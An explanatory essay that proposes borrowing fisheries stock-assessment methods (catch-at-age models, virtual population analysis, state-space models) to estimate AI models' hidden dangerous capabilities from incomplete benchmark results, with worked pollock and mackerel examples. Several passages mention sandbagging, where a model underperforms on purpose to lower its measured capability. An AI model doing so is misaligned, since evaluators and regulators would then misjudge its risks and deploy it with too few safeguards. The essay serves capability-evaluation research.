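# Fish stock assessment as a template for estimating the hidden capabilities of AI models

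## Two quantities that cannot be counted directly

A fish stock assessment estimates how many fish a managed population holds and how heavily people are fishing it. Governments use these estimates to set catch limits. Nobody can count the fish directly because they live under water, move about, and are mostly never encountered by boats or research ships. Scientists instead work backwards from the fish that are caught. For stocks with good data, they use a method called statistical catch-at-age assessment, in which they write one model of how the population grows and dies and another of how catches and surveys sample it, then fit the two together.

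People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a problem similar to that of fisheries scientists. They want to know what a model can do, but they have only its scores on some tests. The tests cover only part of what matters, and someone chose which to run and which results to publish. A method built for fish might help estimate what an AI model can do, but so far this is only a proposal, and the two problems are very different in some ways.

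### What a stock assessment estimates

A stock is a fish population that scientists assess and managers regulate as one unit. *Fish Stock Assessment 101 Series* (2012), from the US government's fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, defines the simplest case as a group of one species that lives in one area and mixes enough to breed. Managers most want to know the spawning stock biomass, the total weight of mature fish in the stock (in many assessments, of mature females only). They also want to know the fishing mortality, the rate at which fish die from fishing.

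NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) lists three questions for a stock assessment to answer: what catch rate best balances conservation and use, whether the stock has shrunk so far that it can no longer produce its maximum sustainable yield, and whether the recent catch rate is too high. US law covers more than 500 stocks, and NOAA assesses about 200 of them a year. Cope (2024) writes in *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum* that a direct and fairly certain measurement of abundance, over a stock's whole range and many generations, is "the exceptionally rare case".

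Managers of Northeast Atlantic mackerel rely on a model's estimate of the stock instead of a count. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises the governments around the North Atlantic, put the spawning stock at 2,740,823 tonnes in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Such estimates are uncertain even for years long past. For 1998, the best estimate is 3.19 million tonnes, with a 95% interval from 2.77 to 3.68 million. ICES had also just revised its methods, which raised the estimated size of the stock, mostly because its scientists changed their assumption about natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. Since the new estimate was still below the limit of 3.07 million tonnes that ICES uses for this stock, it advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than its advice for the year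 before.

A year later, the advised catch doubled. Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that ICES now recommends 352,938 tonnes for 2027 and estimates the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, attributes the increase to the stock's return above the precautionary limit. Yet the 2025 forecast put the 2026 spawning stock at only 2.78 million tonnes even if all fishing stopped. Some of the difference may come from new fish, and some may come from a revised estimate of fish that were already there.

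### Where the fish data come from

Catch is the most basic record. Monitors at the dock record landings, skippers log where they fished and with what gear, observers on some boats note what the crew throws back, and interviewers telephone anglers. Any of these records can be wrong. ICES gives mackerel catches from before 2000 very little weight because it suspects considerable underreporting.

Biologists tell a fish's age by counting the rings in its ear bones, or otoliths, which grow one ring each year. They do this for a sample of fish to convert a tonnage into the number of fish of each age. All the fish in a stock born in the same year form a cohort, and the catch-at-age method depends on following each cohort as its numbers fall.

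Research surveys provide the cleanest data on abundance. A research or chartered vessel samples hundreds of places across the stock's range, using the same methods every year. This gives a relative index of abundance. If the survey catches twice as many fish as last year, the stock has probably about doubled, but the number of fish in it can't be determined from the survey alone. For mackerel, ICES uses an egg count every three years, an annual summer survey, and recaptures of fish with radio-frequency tags.

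Another measure is catch per unit of effort, which is how much a boat catches per day or per haul. It is cheap to collect because the boats are out anyway, and NOAA uses it to supplement or replace surveys. NOAA Fisheries' *Understanding Population Assessments* classes it, like all data from the fishing fleet, as "fishery-dependent". It can mislead because skippers go where the fish are. In the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland, catch per unit of effort rose while the stock was shrinking. The assessment model treated the catch rate as proportional to biomass, so its biomass estimates were too high, and Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) count these overestimates among the contributors to the collapse. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992 and about 30,000 people lost their work, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*. The story has become a standard lesson,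 perhaps too quickly. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, objected that not every lesson people draw from the cod had been checked against the data, and examined this one in particular.

### What an AI evaluator wants to know

The hidden quantity on the AI side is latent capability, which is what a model can do, as inferred from test scores. The capabilities of concern include hacking, helping to design biological weapons, and manipulating people. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list ways a model could cause harm, design safer "proxy" tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays its release or the next round of training until the risk has been dealt with. If the model fails, the developer tends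 to conclude that it is safe to deploy.

How much anyone can find out about a model's capabilities depends on their access. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Someone who holds them can write new tests, attach better tools, or train the model further to see what it can do, much as a surveyor can go back to sea with a different net. An outsider who has only published scores is more like someone working from old landing receipts, who must also guess why some are missing. Paying users and auditors fall between the two. Users can question a model but cannot retrain it, and auditors have whatever access the developer grants. Statistical inference matters most to the outsider, although even someone who holds the weights cannot try everything. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmark scores into a single scale.

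Capability is also distinct from propensity. A capability is something a model can do under some combination of instructions, tools and training, while a propensity is what it tends to do, including any goals it picked up in training. Barnett and Thiergart argue in their sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), that the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring propensities. A "honeypot", a staged situation where a model could do harm apparently unobserved, may expose bad behaviour but cannot establish that the model will behave well elsewhere. Stock assessment cannot help measure propensities, because it estimates an amount. In practice, though, propensity can affect measured capability, since a model inclined to underperform on purpose, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging, will get a low capability score.

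### When a failed test counts as evidence

A success settles something. If a model exploits a software flaw in a test, it can exploit at least that kind of flaw. A failure settles much less, and Barnett and Thiergart's first paper is largely a list of what else must be true before a failure means safety. For a model that already exists they name three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm.
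- The proxy task is a necessary step. Any model that could do the dangerous thing could also do the proxy.
- The evaluators drew out the model's full ability, so that a model able to do the proxy did it when they asked.

The third is easy to get wrong. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

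How much a failed test lowers the chance that a model has a dangerous ability depends on how often models with that ability fail. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has the ability, and *m* the chance that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway. If models without it always fail, the chance that a model that failed has the ability is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 30%. A failure lowers the chance to about 2% if *m* is 5%, but the same result lowers it only to about 18% if *m* is 50%.

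Barnett and Thiergart think the three assumptions might be defensible for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers can, and a developer can help by giving them versions without safety training, or permission to train the model further, while the public gets monitored access. Evaluators lose this advantage if the weights are open or leaked. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

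To judge future models, developers also look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do come first, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop development. Both kinds of ability might instead appear together because they share a cause. The paper proposes regulation under which developers publish and defend their assumptions, outside experts review them, and development stops if the defence is inadequate.

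The sequel goes further and claims that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability. This seems right as a claim about proof. Fisheries scientists cannot prove a bound on the number of mackerel either; they publish an interval that holds if their assumptions do. Cope writes that assessors need stronger assumptions when their data are weaker, and tells them to keep track of every one. An estimate of *m* with an interval that reflected its uncertainty would be useful even though it proved nothing. The hard part is finding data that bear on *m*, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

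### How the two problems line up

In fisheries, selectivity is the relative chance that a given gear catches a fish of a given age or size. A reference point is a level, such as the mackerel limit, that managers compare the estimate with.

| Fisheries | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Latent capability | **Weak**: capability has no natural unit, and a finished model does not breed or die |
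| Research survey | Standard test, run the same way on every model | Fair |
| Catch | Evidence from real use | **Weak**: fishing removes fish and leaves a weighed record; use removes nothing, and much of it leaves no public record |
| Gear selectivity | Test coverage | Fair, unless the model underperforms on purpose |
| Reference point | Capability threshold | **Weak** in its basis, fair in its use |

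The catch row is the hardest to apply to AI models. Fishing removes fish from the sea, so the tonnage landed helps an assessment estimate absolute numbers. Using a chatbot doesn't use up its abilities, so usage gives no similar help in estimating their extent.

A capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, plays much the same role in decisions as a reference point. But ICES based its mackerel limit on the stock's own history, using the lowest spawning stock that still produced plenty of young fish, in 2002, 2004 and 2005. AI developers have no comparable record of what happened after models passed a threshold. Even with such a record, scientists can revise the limit. After Canadian scientists reworked the northern cod assessment in 2023, they lowered the limit and the stock's official status improved greatly, although Paul Regular, who leads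 the assessment, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the amount of cod in the water had not changed.

The two fields also differ in which error is unsafe. Overestimating a fish stock is unsafe because managers then allow too much fishing. With AI, the unsafe error is underestimating a model's capabilities, because the developer then releases it with too few safeguards. As a result, different flaws in the data are tolerable. If a survey net misses the largest fish and nobody corrects for it, the stock looks smaller than it is, which costs fishing crews income but doesn't harm the fish. A test that misses an ability makes a model look weaker than it is, and AI tests normally have incomplete coverage. The safety margin also belongs on the opposite side of the limit. ICES keeps a second threshold for mackerel at 4.12 million tonnes, above the limit, to allow for error in the estimate. The equivalent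 for AI would sit below the capability threshold, so that safeguards start early. Erring on that side causes delay and expense, as a needlessly low quota does.

### Has anyone tried it?

Apparently no one has applied stock-assessment methods to AI evaluation, though the check was light. A web search and a search of a preprint archive returned only work on fish, such as *Towards Machine Learning-based Fish Stock Assessment* (2023), which applies machine learning to stock assessment. Neither search targeted the forums where AI safety researchers post informal work, so an attempt may exist there.

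Researchers have applied other methods from ecology to AI models. In the closest example, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many theorems a language model knows. In their main set-up, they sent a model 30,000 requests for twenty theorems each, checked the answers against Wikipedia and mathematical databases, and counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice, three times and so on. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species they have not yet seen, since many species seen only once suggest many more not seen at all. If *n*₁ theorems appeared once, *n*₂ twice and *n*₃ three times, the raw estimate of new ones in *t* times as many further requests is *tn*₁ − *t*²*n*₂ + *t*³*n*₃ and so on. This series is unstable when *t* is large, and Li and colleagues set *t* at 100, so they used a version that gives less weight to the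 later terms.

The correction can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Li and colleagues summarise their results by saying that models typically express 20–50% of what they know, but seven of the nine models in their theorem test had already named more than half of their estimated total. The method predicts what would surface if someone kept asking in the same way, so it could miss a dangerous ability that surfaces only when someone asks differently.

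Capture-recapture is a second borrowed method, in which two people search for the same things separately and the overlap between their lists indicates how much both missed. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ items on the lists and *m* on both, the estimated total is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. Lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common therefore give an estimate of about 60 items, about ten of them on neither list. Software engineers have long estimated leftover bugs this way, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the idea to the unlogged actions of AI agents, so far on synthetic data. When some items are easier for everyone to find, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low, which is the worse direction for an error about dangerous abilities. Unlike a catch-at-age model, which follows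 cohorts from year to year, neither the two-list formula nor the theorem count tracks a hidden quantity over time.

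## How a catch-at-age model reconstructs a fish population

A catch-at-age model starts with a guess at how many fish entered the stock each year and how hard the fleet fished them. It applies rules for ageing and death to calculate the number of fish of every age in every year. It then uses further rules to predict what the boats would have landed and what the surveys would have found. A computer adjusts the guess until these predictions match the records as closely as possible.

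The example throughout is walleye pollock in the eastern Bering Sea, a relative of cod with an annual catch of more than a million tonnes. The equations are slightly simplified from *EBS pollock model equations*. Most of the data and results come from *Assessment of walleye pollock in the eastern Bering Sea* (Ianelli, Honkalehto and colleagues, 2024).

### How the population changes

Write *N*(*a*, *y*) for the number of fish of age *a* alive at the start of year *y*. A year later the survivors are one year older:

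*N*(*a* + 1, *y* + 1) = *N*(*a*, *y*) × exp(−*Z*(*a*, *y*)), where *Z*(*a*, *y*) = *M* + *s*(*a*)*F*(*y*)

Here *M* is natural mortality and *F*(*y*) is fishing mortality in year *y* for the ages that the gear catches best. The selectivity *s*(*a*) scales fishing mortality down for the other ages. Both mortality rates apply continuously to a shrinking population, so the share of fish that die in a year is smaller than the rate. The pollock assessment sets *M* at 0.3 for fish aged three and over, which means about 26% of them would die each year if nobody fished. The last age class, 15 for pollock, also includes all older fish.

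Fisheries scientists call multiplying an age pattern by a yearly level separability. It is a strong assumption, but they need it to limit how much the model has to estimate. The pollock fishery's age records cover 60 years and 15 age classes, which gives 900 catches at age. If every age in every year had its own fishing rate, the model would have to estimate 900 rates plus the starting sizes of 74 cohorts, which is more unknowns than data. Separability reduces the unknowns to 148. Fleets do change where and how they fish, so the pollock model lets the age pattern drift from year to year, with a penalty on large jumps.

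Since a cohort can only shrink, the model also needs a supply of young fish. This is recruitment, the number that enter at the youngest age in the model, which is one for pollock and two for Alaska sablefish. Recruitment depends partly on the spawning stock biomass:

*B*(*y*) = the sum over ages of *w*(*a*) × *φ*(*a*) × *N*(*a*, *y*)

where *w* is the average weight of a fish and *φ* the share that are mature. For pollock the sum counts only females. A common formula for the expected number of recruits is the Beverton–Holt curve:

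*R* = 4*hR*₀*B* / [*B*₀(1 − *h*) + (5*h* − 1)*B*]

*R*₀ and *B*₀ are the recruitment and spawning biomass of the stock without fishing. Steepness, *h*, is the share of *R*₀ that the stock produces when spawning biomass has dropped to 20% of *B*₀. With an *h* of 0.7, a common default, a stock at half of *B*₀ produces 90% of *R*₀.

Real recruitment scatters widely around any such curve, because most eggs and larvae die and the weather affects how many. The model therefore multiplies the curve by a random factor for each year. In the 2019 pollock assessment, the natural logarithm of this factor had a standard deviation of 1, so a year one standard deviation above the curve would have 2.7 times as many recruits as the curve predicts. Because the curve predicts the size of any single cohort poorly, the model estimates it mostly from later catches and surveys.

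### How the population produces data

Over a year, *N*(1 − exp(−*Z*)) fish of a given age die. Fishing causes a share *F*/*Z* of the deaths, where *F* now stands for the rate at that age, so the catch is:

*C* = (*F*/*Z*) × *N* × (1 − exp(−*Z*))

This is the Baranov catch equation, named after the Russian biologist Fedor Baranov. Multiplying the number of fish caught at each age by their average weight and adding up the results gives the tonnage that should appear in the landing records.

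The model predicts a survey's result by multiplying the fish available to the survey's gear by the catchability, *q*, which converts fish in the sea into survey units. Unless something else determines *q*, the survey shows only a trend. Pollock surveys take place in summer, so the model first subtracts half a year's deaths. It ignores the fish that the surveys themselves kill, about 0.02% of all removals.

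Survey errors are usually lognormal, so they multiply the true value instead of adding to it. A reading of double the true value is then as likely as a reading of half the true value.

The age data need a different error model because they come from a sample. Suppose scientists age *n* fish and find a share *p*(*a*) at each age *a*, while the model predicts *p̂*(*a*). If each fish were drawn independently at random, the counts would follow a multinomial distribution, and the misfit would be −*n* times the sum of *p*(*a*) ln *p̂*(*a*) over all ages.

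One haul often brings up fish of similar age, so analysts normally set the sample size *n* well below the number of fish they aged. They also allow for misread ear bones. They use how often two readers agree on the same bone to estimate how many five-year-olds are recorded as four or six, then spread the model's predicted catch across neighboring ages to match. Late in the fitting, the pollock model switches to a formula that limits how much one unusual proportion can add to the misfit.

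### One cohort, three catches

Suppose that 1,000 fish of a cohort are alive at the start of a year, *M* is 0.2, *F* is 0.3, and fish of this age are fully vulnerable to the gear. *Z* is then 0.5, and 607 fish survive the year. Of the 393 that die, the fleet catches 236 and 157 die of natural causes. If the rates stay the same, the fleet catches 143 in the second year and 87 in the third, after which 223 fish are left.

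The analyst has only the three catches, which total 466 fish, so the cohort must have had at least that many. If fishing mortality was constant, the analyst can also calculate the cohort's starting size. Each catch is 61% of the one before, which makes total mortality, *Z*, 0.5. Subtracting natural mortality, *M*, of 0.2 leaves fishing mortality, *F*, of 0.3. At that rate, the fleet catches 23.6% of the cohort in a year. It caught 236 fish in the first year, so the cohort began with 1,000.

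If fishing mortality may have changed, many population histories fit the same catches. Each row below is one history that produces catches of 236, 143 and 87 with *M* at 0.2.

| Fish at the start | *F*, year 1 | *F*, year 2 | *F*, year 3 | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 223 |
| 1,400 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 442 |

The analyst needs other information to choose between them. Some comes from other cohorts, which lived through the same years and, under separability, share the same *F*(*y*). If there is no sign in their catches that fishing intensified, a starting size of 800 becomes hard to believe. A good enough survey could also distinguish the three rows, because by the start of the third year the cohort has fallen to 29% of its initial size in the top row, 37% in the middle one and 45% in the bottom one.

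### Fitting everything at once

The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given set of parameter values, determines how good the survey must be. Programs work with its negative logarithm, which is smaller when the fit is better. For one survey reading with lognormal error of size *σ*, the negative logarithm is [ln(observed/predicted)]² / (2*σ*²) plus a constant. The program adds up the terms for all the catches, surveys and age samples, adds penalties for parameter values that the analysts consider implausible, and looks for the values that minimize the total. Adding the terms assumes that the errors in different sources are independent.

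The assumed error sizes determine how much each data source influences the fit. In the pollock model's equations, *σ* is 0.05 for the total catch, while Ianelli and colleagues give the acoustic survey an average error of 20%. The penalty for missing the catch by a given percentage is therefore sixteen times the penalty for missing the acoustic survey by the same percentage.

Suppose a survey measured the example cohort at the start of each year and matched the middle row of the table perfectly. If the survey's error is 20%, assuming a start of either 800 or 1,400 fish raises the total by about 0.3, even with the best-fitting *q* for each. By the usual rule, a 95% interval includes every value that raises the total by less than 1.92, so both are well inside it. If the error is 5%, the total rises by 5.3 for 800 fish and 4.4 for 1,400, and the interval excludes both. This method, in which the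 analyst fixes one quantity at a series of values and refits everything else each time, is called a profile likelihood.

Profiles take a long time to compute for a large model, so the pollock software instead measures how sharply the total curves upward around its lowest point. It uses that curvature to compute variances for every parameter and for derived quantities such as spawning biomass. Bayesian analysts draw thousands of parameter sets in proportion to their probability and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

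All these intervals assume that the equations and any parameters the analyst has fixed are correct. In the constant-fishing version of the example, an *M* of 0.1 gives a starting size of 750 and an *M* of 0.3 gives 1,500, with the same catches and an equally good fit. An interval calculated with *M* fixed at 0.2 omits this uncertainty. ICES's mackerel estimate shifted in the same way when ICES revised its assumption about natural mortality.

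The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the code. Lambert and Ehresmann (2026), in *2026 Northern Southeast Inside Subdistrict Sablefish Management Plan and Stock Assessment*, report one such mistake for a sablefish stock managed by the state of Alaska. Crews there release small fish, most of which survive. The model used since 2022 had twice applied both the chance that a crew keeps a fish and the death rate of released fish. Correcting this lowered the estimated abundance for 2026 by 12%. It also raised the maximum recommended catch by 32%, because the stock could withstand heavier fishing under the corrected model.

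### From exact catches to catches with error

An older method, virtual population analysis, treats the catch at age as exact. The analyst works backwards, starting with a guess at how many fish of a cohort are left at the end, then adding back each year's catch and natural deaths. A common shortcut pretends that the fleet takes its whole catch in the middle of the year:

*N*(*y*) = *N*(*y* + 1) × exp(*M*) + *C*(*y*) × exp(*M*/2)

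From the 223 fish left at the end of the third year and that year's catch of 87, the model estimates that there were about 368 fish at the start of the year. Repeating the calculation for the two earlier years gives about 1,000 fish at the start of the first year.

The table above shows the method's results for three different final guesses. Guessing 114 survivors instead of the true 223 is almost 50% too low, but it makes the estimated starting size only 20% too low. Guessing 442, nearly double the true number, makes the starting size 40% too high. The relative error shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−*F*) for every year of catches, so after seven years at an *F* of 0.3 only about an eighth of it is left. The method therefore gives good estimates of cohorts that the fleet has nearly fished out, provided that the catches and *M* are right. It gives poor estimates of young cohorts because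 those estimates depend almost entirely on the final guess. This matters because next year's catch limit is based on the young cohorts. Users reduce the problem by adding catch rates for each age from research surveys or selected fishing fleets, which FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes as the indices most often used with the method.

Virtual population analysis treats the recorded catches as exact, so ageing errors carry through to its population estimates. When age readers misjudge some fish from a large cohort as a year older or younger, the method counts those fish as members of the neighbouring cohorts. It also needs catch-at-age data for every year.

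In *A General Theory for Analyzing Catch at Age Data* (1982), David Fournier and Chris Archibald treated the recorded ages as a random sample from the true catch, so the records could differ from the model's predictions by a plausible amount of sampling error. Their model could also use records of fishing effort and information about ageing errors. Analysts could now calculate the population forwards in time, as in the equations above, even where data were missing. To do this, they had to assume a pattern for how fishing rates vary, usually separability, and a size for the errors. By 1998, when *MULTIFAN-CL* applied a method developed from this one to South Pacific albacore tuna, age-structured models had become the preferred method for many assessments. The pollock model also takes its basic equations from Fournier and Archibald.

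### Letting the population itself vary

Most assessment teams today use an existing program instead of writing their own. Stock Synthesis, developed by Richard Methot at NOAA, is a general program that users set up through input files. It can represent several fleets, areas and seasons, separate males from females, and fit lengths as well as ages, which is useful where scientists have measured many fish but aged few. In its usual form, recruitment varies at random, and each cohort then declines exactly according to the mortality equation.

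Real cohorts are less regular. The bottom-trawl survey found fewer pollock born in 2018 when it went out in 2023 than it had in 2022, and then more of them in 2024. Since a closed cohort can't grow in number, either the net caught a different share of it each time or fish swam in from outside the survey area. An ordinary catch-at-age model has to blame the survey. A state-space model can blame either one, because it adds random variation to the population as well as to the data:

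ln *N*(*a* + 1, *y* + 1) = ln *N*(*a*, *y*) − *Z*(*a*, *y*) + *η*

The new term, *η*, covers anything the equation leaves out, such as migration or a year of unusual predation. If *η* has a standard deviation of 0.1, the example cohort's 607 expected survivors become a range of about 500 to 740.

SAM, the State-space Assessment Model, is one such program. Anders Nielsen and Casper Berg developed it in Denmark, and ICES uses it for many stocks, including mackerel. It lets fishing mortality at each age vary from year to year, with neighbouring ages tending to change together, so it doesn't have to assume strict separability. WHAM, the Woods Hole Assessment Model, comes from NOAA's laboratory in Massachusetts. It allows similar variation in numbers, natural mortality and selectivity, and can link that variation to measurements such as water temperature.

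A separate *η* for every age and year would let the model fit almost anything if the program chose them all freely. State-space programs instead average the likelihood over all the paths the population might have taken, giving each path a weight equal to its probability. *Current Alaskan sablefish stock assessment model* sets out the formula:

*L*(*θ*) = ∫ Pr(data | *u*, *θ*) × Pr(*u* | *θ*) d*u*

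where *u* stands for all the random terms and *θ* for the ordinary parameters, including the standard deviation of *η*. The integral generally has no exact solution. Software approximates it by fitting a bell curve around the most probable path, a technique known as the Laplace approximation.

The benefit is that the data help determine how variable the population is, whereas in the older pollock model analysts chose a variance of 0.04 for yearly changes in the bottom-trawl survey's selectivity. The drawback is that a noisy survey and an erratic population can produce very similar data. If the series is short, the program may attribute the variation to the wrong one, which affects the estimate for the latest year. After an unusually high survey reading, the estimate will barely change if the model attributes the reading to survey error, but it will rise considerably if the model attributes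 it to a change in the population.

The pollock team has been moving towards these tools. *Research and developments on the eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock stock assessment* (Ianelli, McGilliard and Wassermann, 2025) describes how the team rewrote the model after an outside review, using RTMB, a package built for models with random effects. The new version gave nearly the same results as the old one and lets selectivity and recruitment vary more flexibly.

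### Pollock in the eastern Bering Sea

The pollock assessment has unusually good data.

| Source | Years |
|---|---|
| Total catch | 1964–2024 |
| Ages in the catch | 1964–2023 |
| Catch rates of Japanese trawlers | 1965–1976 |
| Bottom-trawl survey | 1982–2024, except 2020 |
| Acoustic survey, which measures echoes from fish in midwater | 19 years between 1994 and 2024 |
| Echo-sounder readings from the boats that do the bottom-trawl survey | 2006–2024, except 2020 |

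Observers or cameras have monitored nearly all pollock fishing since 2011, and the error in the total catch is around 1%. The surveys are less certain and cover different parts of the stock. Two- and three-year-old pollock mostly swim in midwater, where a net on the seabed rarely catches them. The surveys disagreed in 2024, when the bottom-trawl estimate was about 1.66 times its long-term average, while the acoustic estimate had fallen 25% in two years to 10% below its own average. Six-year-olds, born in 2018, made up 47% of the acoustic survey's biomass.

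Ianelli and colleagues fitted the model to all of these data and projected a female spawning biomass of 3.118 million tonnes for 2025 and 3.342 million for 2026. A year earlier, the same model had projected 3.255 million for 2025, so the new data lowered that figure by 4%. Estimates of single cohorts can change much more. In 2003, the assessment estimated that the 1996 cohort had included 43 billion one-year-olds. By 2007, after four more years of data, the estimate had fallen to 32 billion.

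The next assessment was due in late 2025, but a US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November left the federal scientists without time to finish it, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Stock Assessment (SAFE) Reports*. The council now lists a 2026 pollock assessment, so the 2024 projections are no longer the newest. The 2025 bottom-trawl survey did go ahead, and NOAA (2026) reports that it estimated 3.8 million tonnes of pollock, less than half of the 8.5 million tonnes of fish aged three and over that the 2024 assessment had projected for that year. Both figures can be right, because a net on the seabed passes under much of the stock and the model allows for that.

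The interval around a current estimate can be wide, as it is for Pacific halibut. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC, 2025) estimated the spawning biomass at the start of 2026 at 166 million pounds, or about 75,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 113 to 272 million pounds. The interval extends 32% below the estimate and 64% above it, a lopsided shape that is common when errors multiply. The interval for mackerel in 1998 extends only 13% below the estimate and 15% above. Those mackerel have since passed through the fishery and left a record of catches, while many of today's halibut do not yet appear in catch records.

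### What would stand in for a cohort of fish

The mortality equation doesn't apply to AI models, because a finished model doesn't die off. Its abilities stay fixed after training, but elicitation improves as people find better prompts and build better tools. A process model for AI would therefore have to describe how much of that fixed ability testers can bring out at different times.

Virtual population analysis uses later catches to raise the minimum estimates for earlier years, since a fish landed at age eight must have been alive at age three. Similarly, if testers draw a new ability out of an old model without retraining it, that ability was within reach when the developer released the model. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on the memory-flaw benchmark with better supporting software is an example. However, supporting software can add abilities of its own. If it includes a second, stronger model,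 the result is only weak evidence about the first model's weights.

Hindsight helps least with the newest model, just as virtual population analysis is least reliable for the youngest cohorts. Fisheries scientists address this by estimating the pattern of fishing from old cohorts and applying it to young ones. Evaluators could similarly retest old, unchanged models with each new generation of prompts and tools, and measure how much the scores rise in the years after release. They could then add a similar allowance to a new model's score, as an estimate of how much a first round of testing typically misses.

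The calculation assumes, much as separability does, that what later elicitation adds to one model roughly predicts what it will add to the next. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because developers change how they train models, and a new model may come with better tools from the start, leaving less to find later. A state-space version could let the allowance drift between generations of models and estimate how fast it drifts, but it would need a long run of repeated tests on the same old models. A fishery produces such a record as a by-product, because boats keep catching each cohort until it is nearly gone. For AI models, someone would have to keep the old ones available and pay to retest them.

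## Models that already infer capability from benchmark scores

AI models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, so their scores are hard to compare. Researchers who track AI progress have borrowed equations from educational testing, where students also sit different exams. These equations are what fisheries scientists would call an observation model. They predict the score that a given hidden capability should produce, allowing for error, so a computer can estimate the capability from the scores. They don't describe how capability changes from one model to the next. Several researchers have tried to add this using the amount of computation used in training, the size of the model, or the passage of time.

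### From exam questions to benchmarks

Item response theory gives each student an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *β*. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

chance = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*α*(*θ* − *β*)])

Here *α* sets how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing right, which is 20% for a question with five options. Two students who took different exams can still get comparable estimates if enough other students answered questions from both exams.

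The research group Epoch AI applies a version of this to whole benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test their models. In its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model with capability *C* should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)])

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, *α*. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (*α* = 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21).

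The curve flattens at both ends, so very high and very low scores carry little information. Two percentage points on ARC-AGI correspond to about 0.4 index points near the middle of the range, but to more than 5 between 97% and 99%.

A benchmark's difficulty and slope relate a model's capability to its score, much as catchability relates the size of a fish stock to a trawl survey's catch. Unlike a survey, a benchmark can't measure further improvement once models have mastered it, so someone has to build a harder one.

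### How Epoch fits the index

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with a Bayesian model. Its likelihood uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and therefore suits percentage scores. The distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999. The standard deviation around an expected score *μ* is:

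2*σ* × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

where *σ* is the benchmark's own noise level. If *σ* is 0.1, scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 99%.

The pollock analysts fixed the error in the total catch at 0.05. Epoch estimates *σ* for each benchmark from the data, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence. But *σ* also includes any variation that a single capability number can't explain. If a developer trained a model heavily on coding, its higher-than-expected coding scores count as noise. The likelihood treats these errors as independent, although a model that beats its expected score on one coding benchmark will probably do so on others. Epoch's intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow for specialised models.

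The priors for capability and difficulty give equal probability to every value in a wide range, so they have little influence on the estimates. For slopes and noise levels, the program estimates from the data how much benchmarks typically differ, and pulls its estimates for poorly measured benchmarks towards typical values. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the range in which scores are informative, but uses all the scores of each model it includes. It reports the average estimate and a 90% interval, on a scale set by giving two well-known models fixed values.

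Epoch uses only benchmark scores as data. It makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training), so shuffling the models' release dates would leave every estimate unchanged. A catch-at-age model would not work if someone shuffled the years.

### A table that is four-fifths empty

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index. Its dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, an average of about seven per model. A full table would have had 6,802 scores, so about 81% of it was empty.

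The equation can handle missing scores because each benchmark's difficulty links the models that took it to those that didn't. On Epoch's current figures, a score of 59% on WeirdML corresponds to a capability of 150, and a score of 25% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 140. Two models with those scores would be about ten points apart even if they had never taken the same test. The comparison is only as good as the two difficulty estimates, which depend on other models that took both benchmarks. The equation also treats missing scores as uninformative, which ignores the possibility that a developer left out a bad result.

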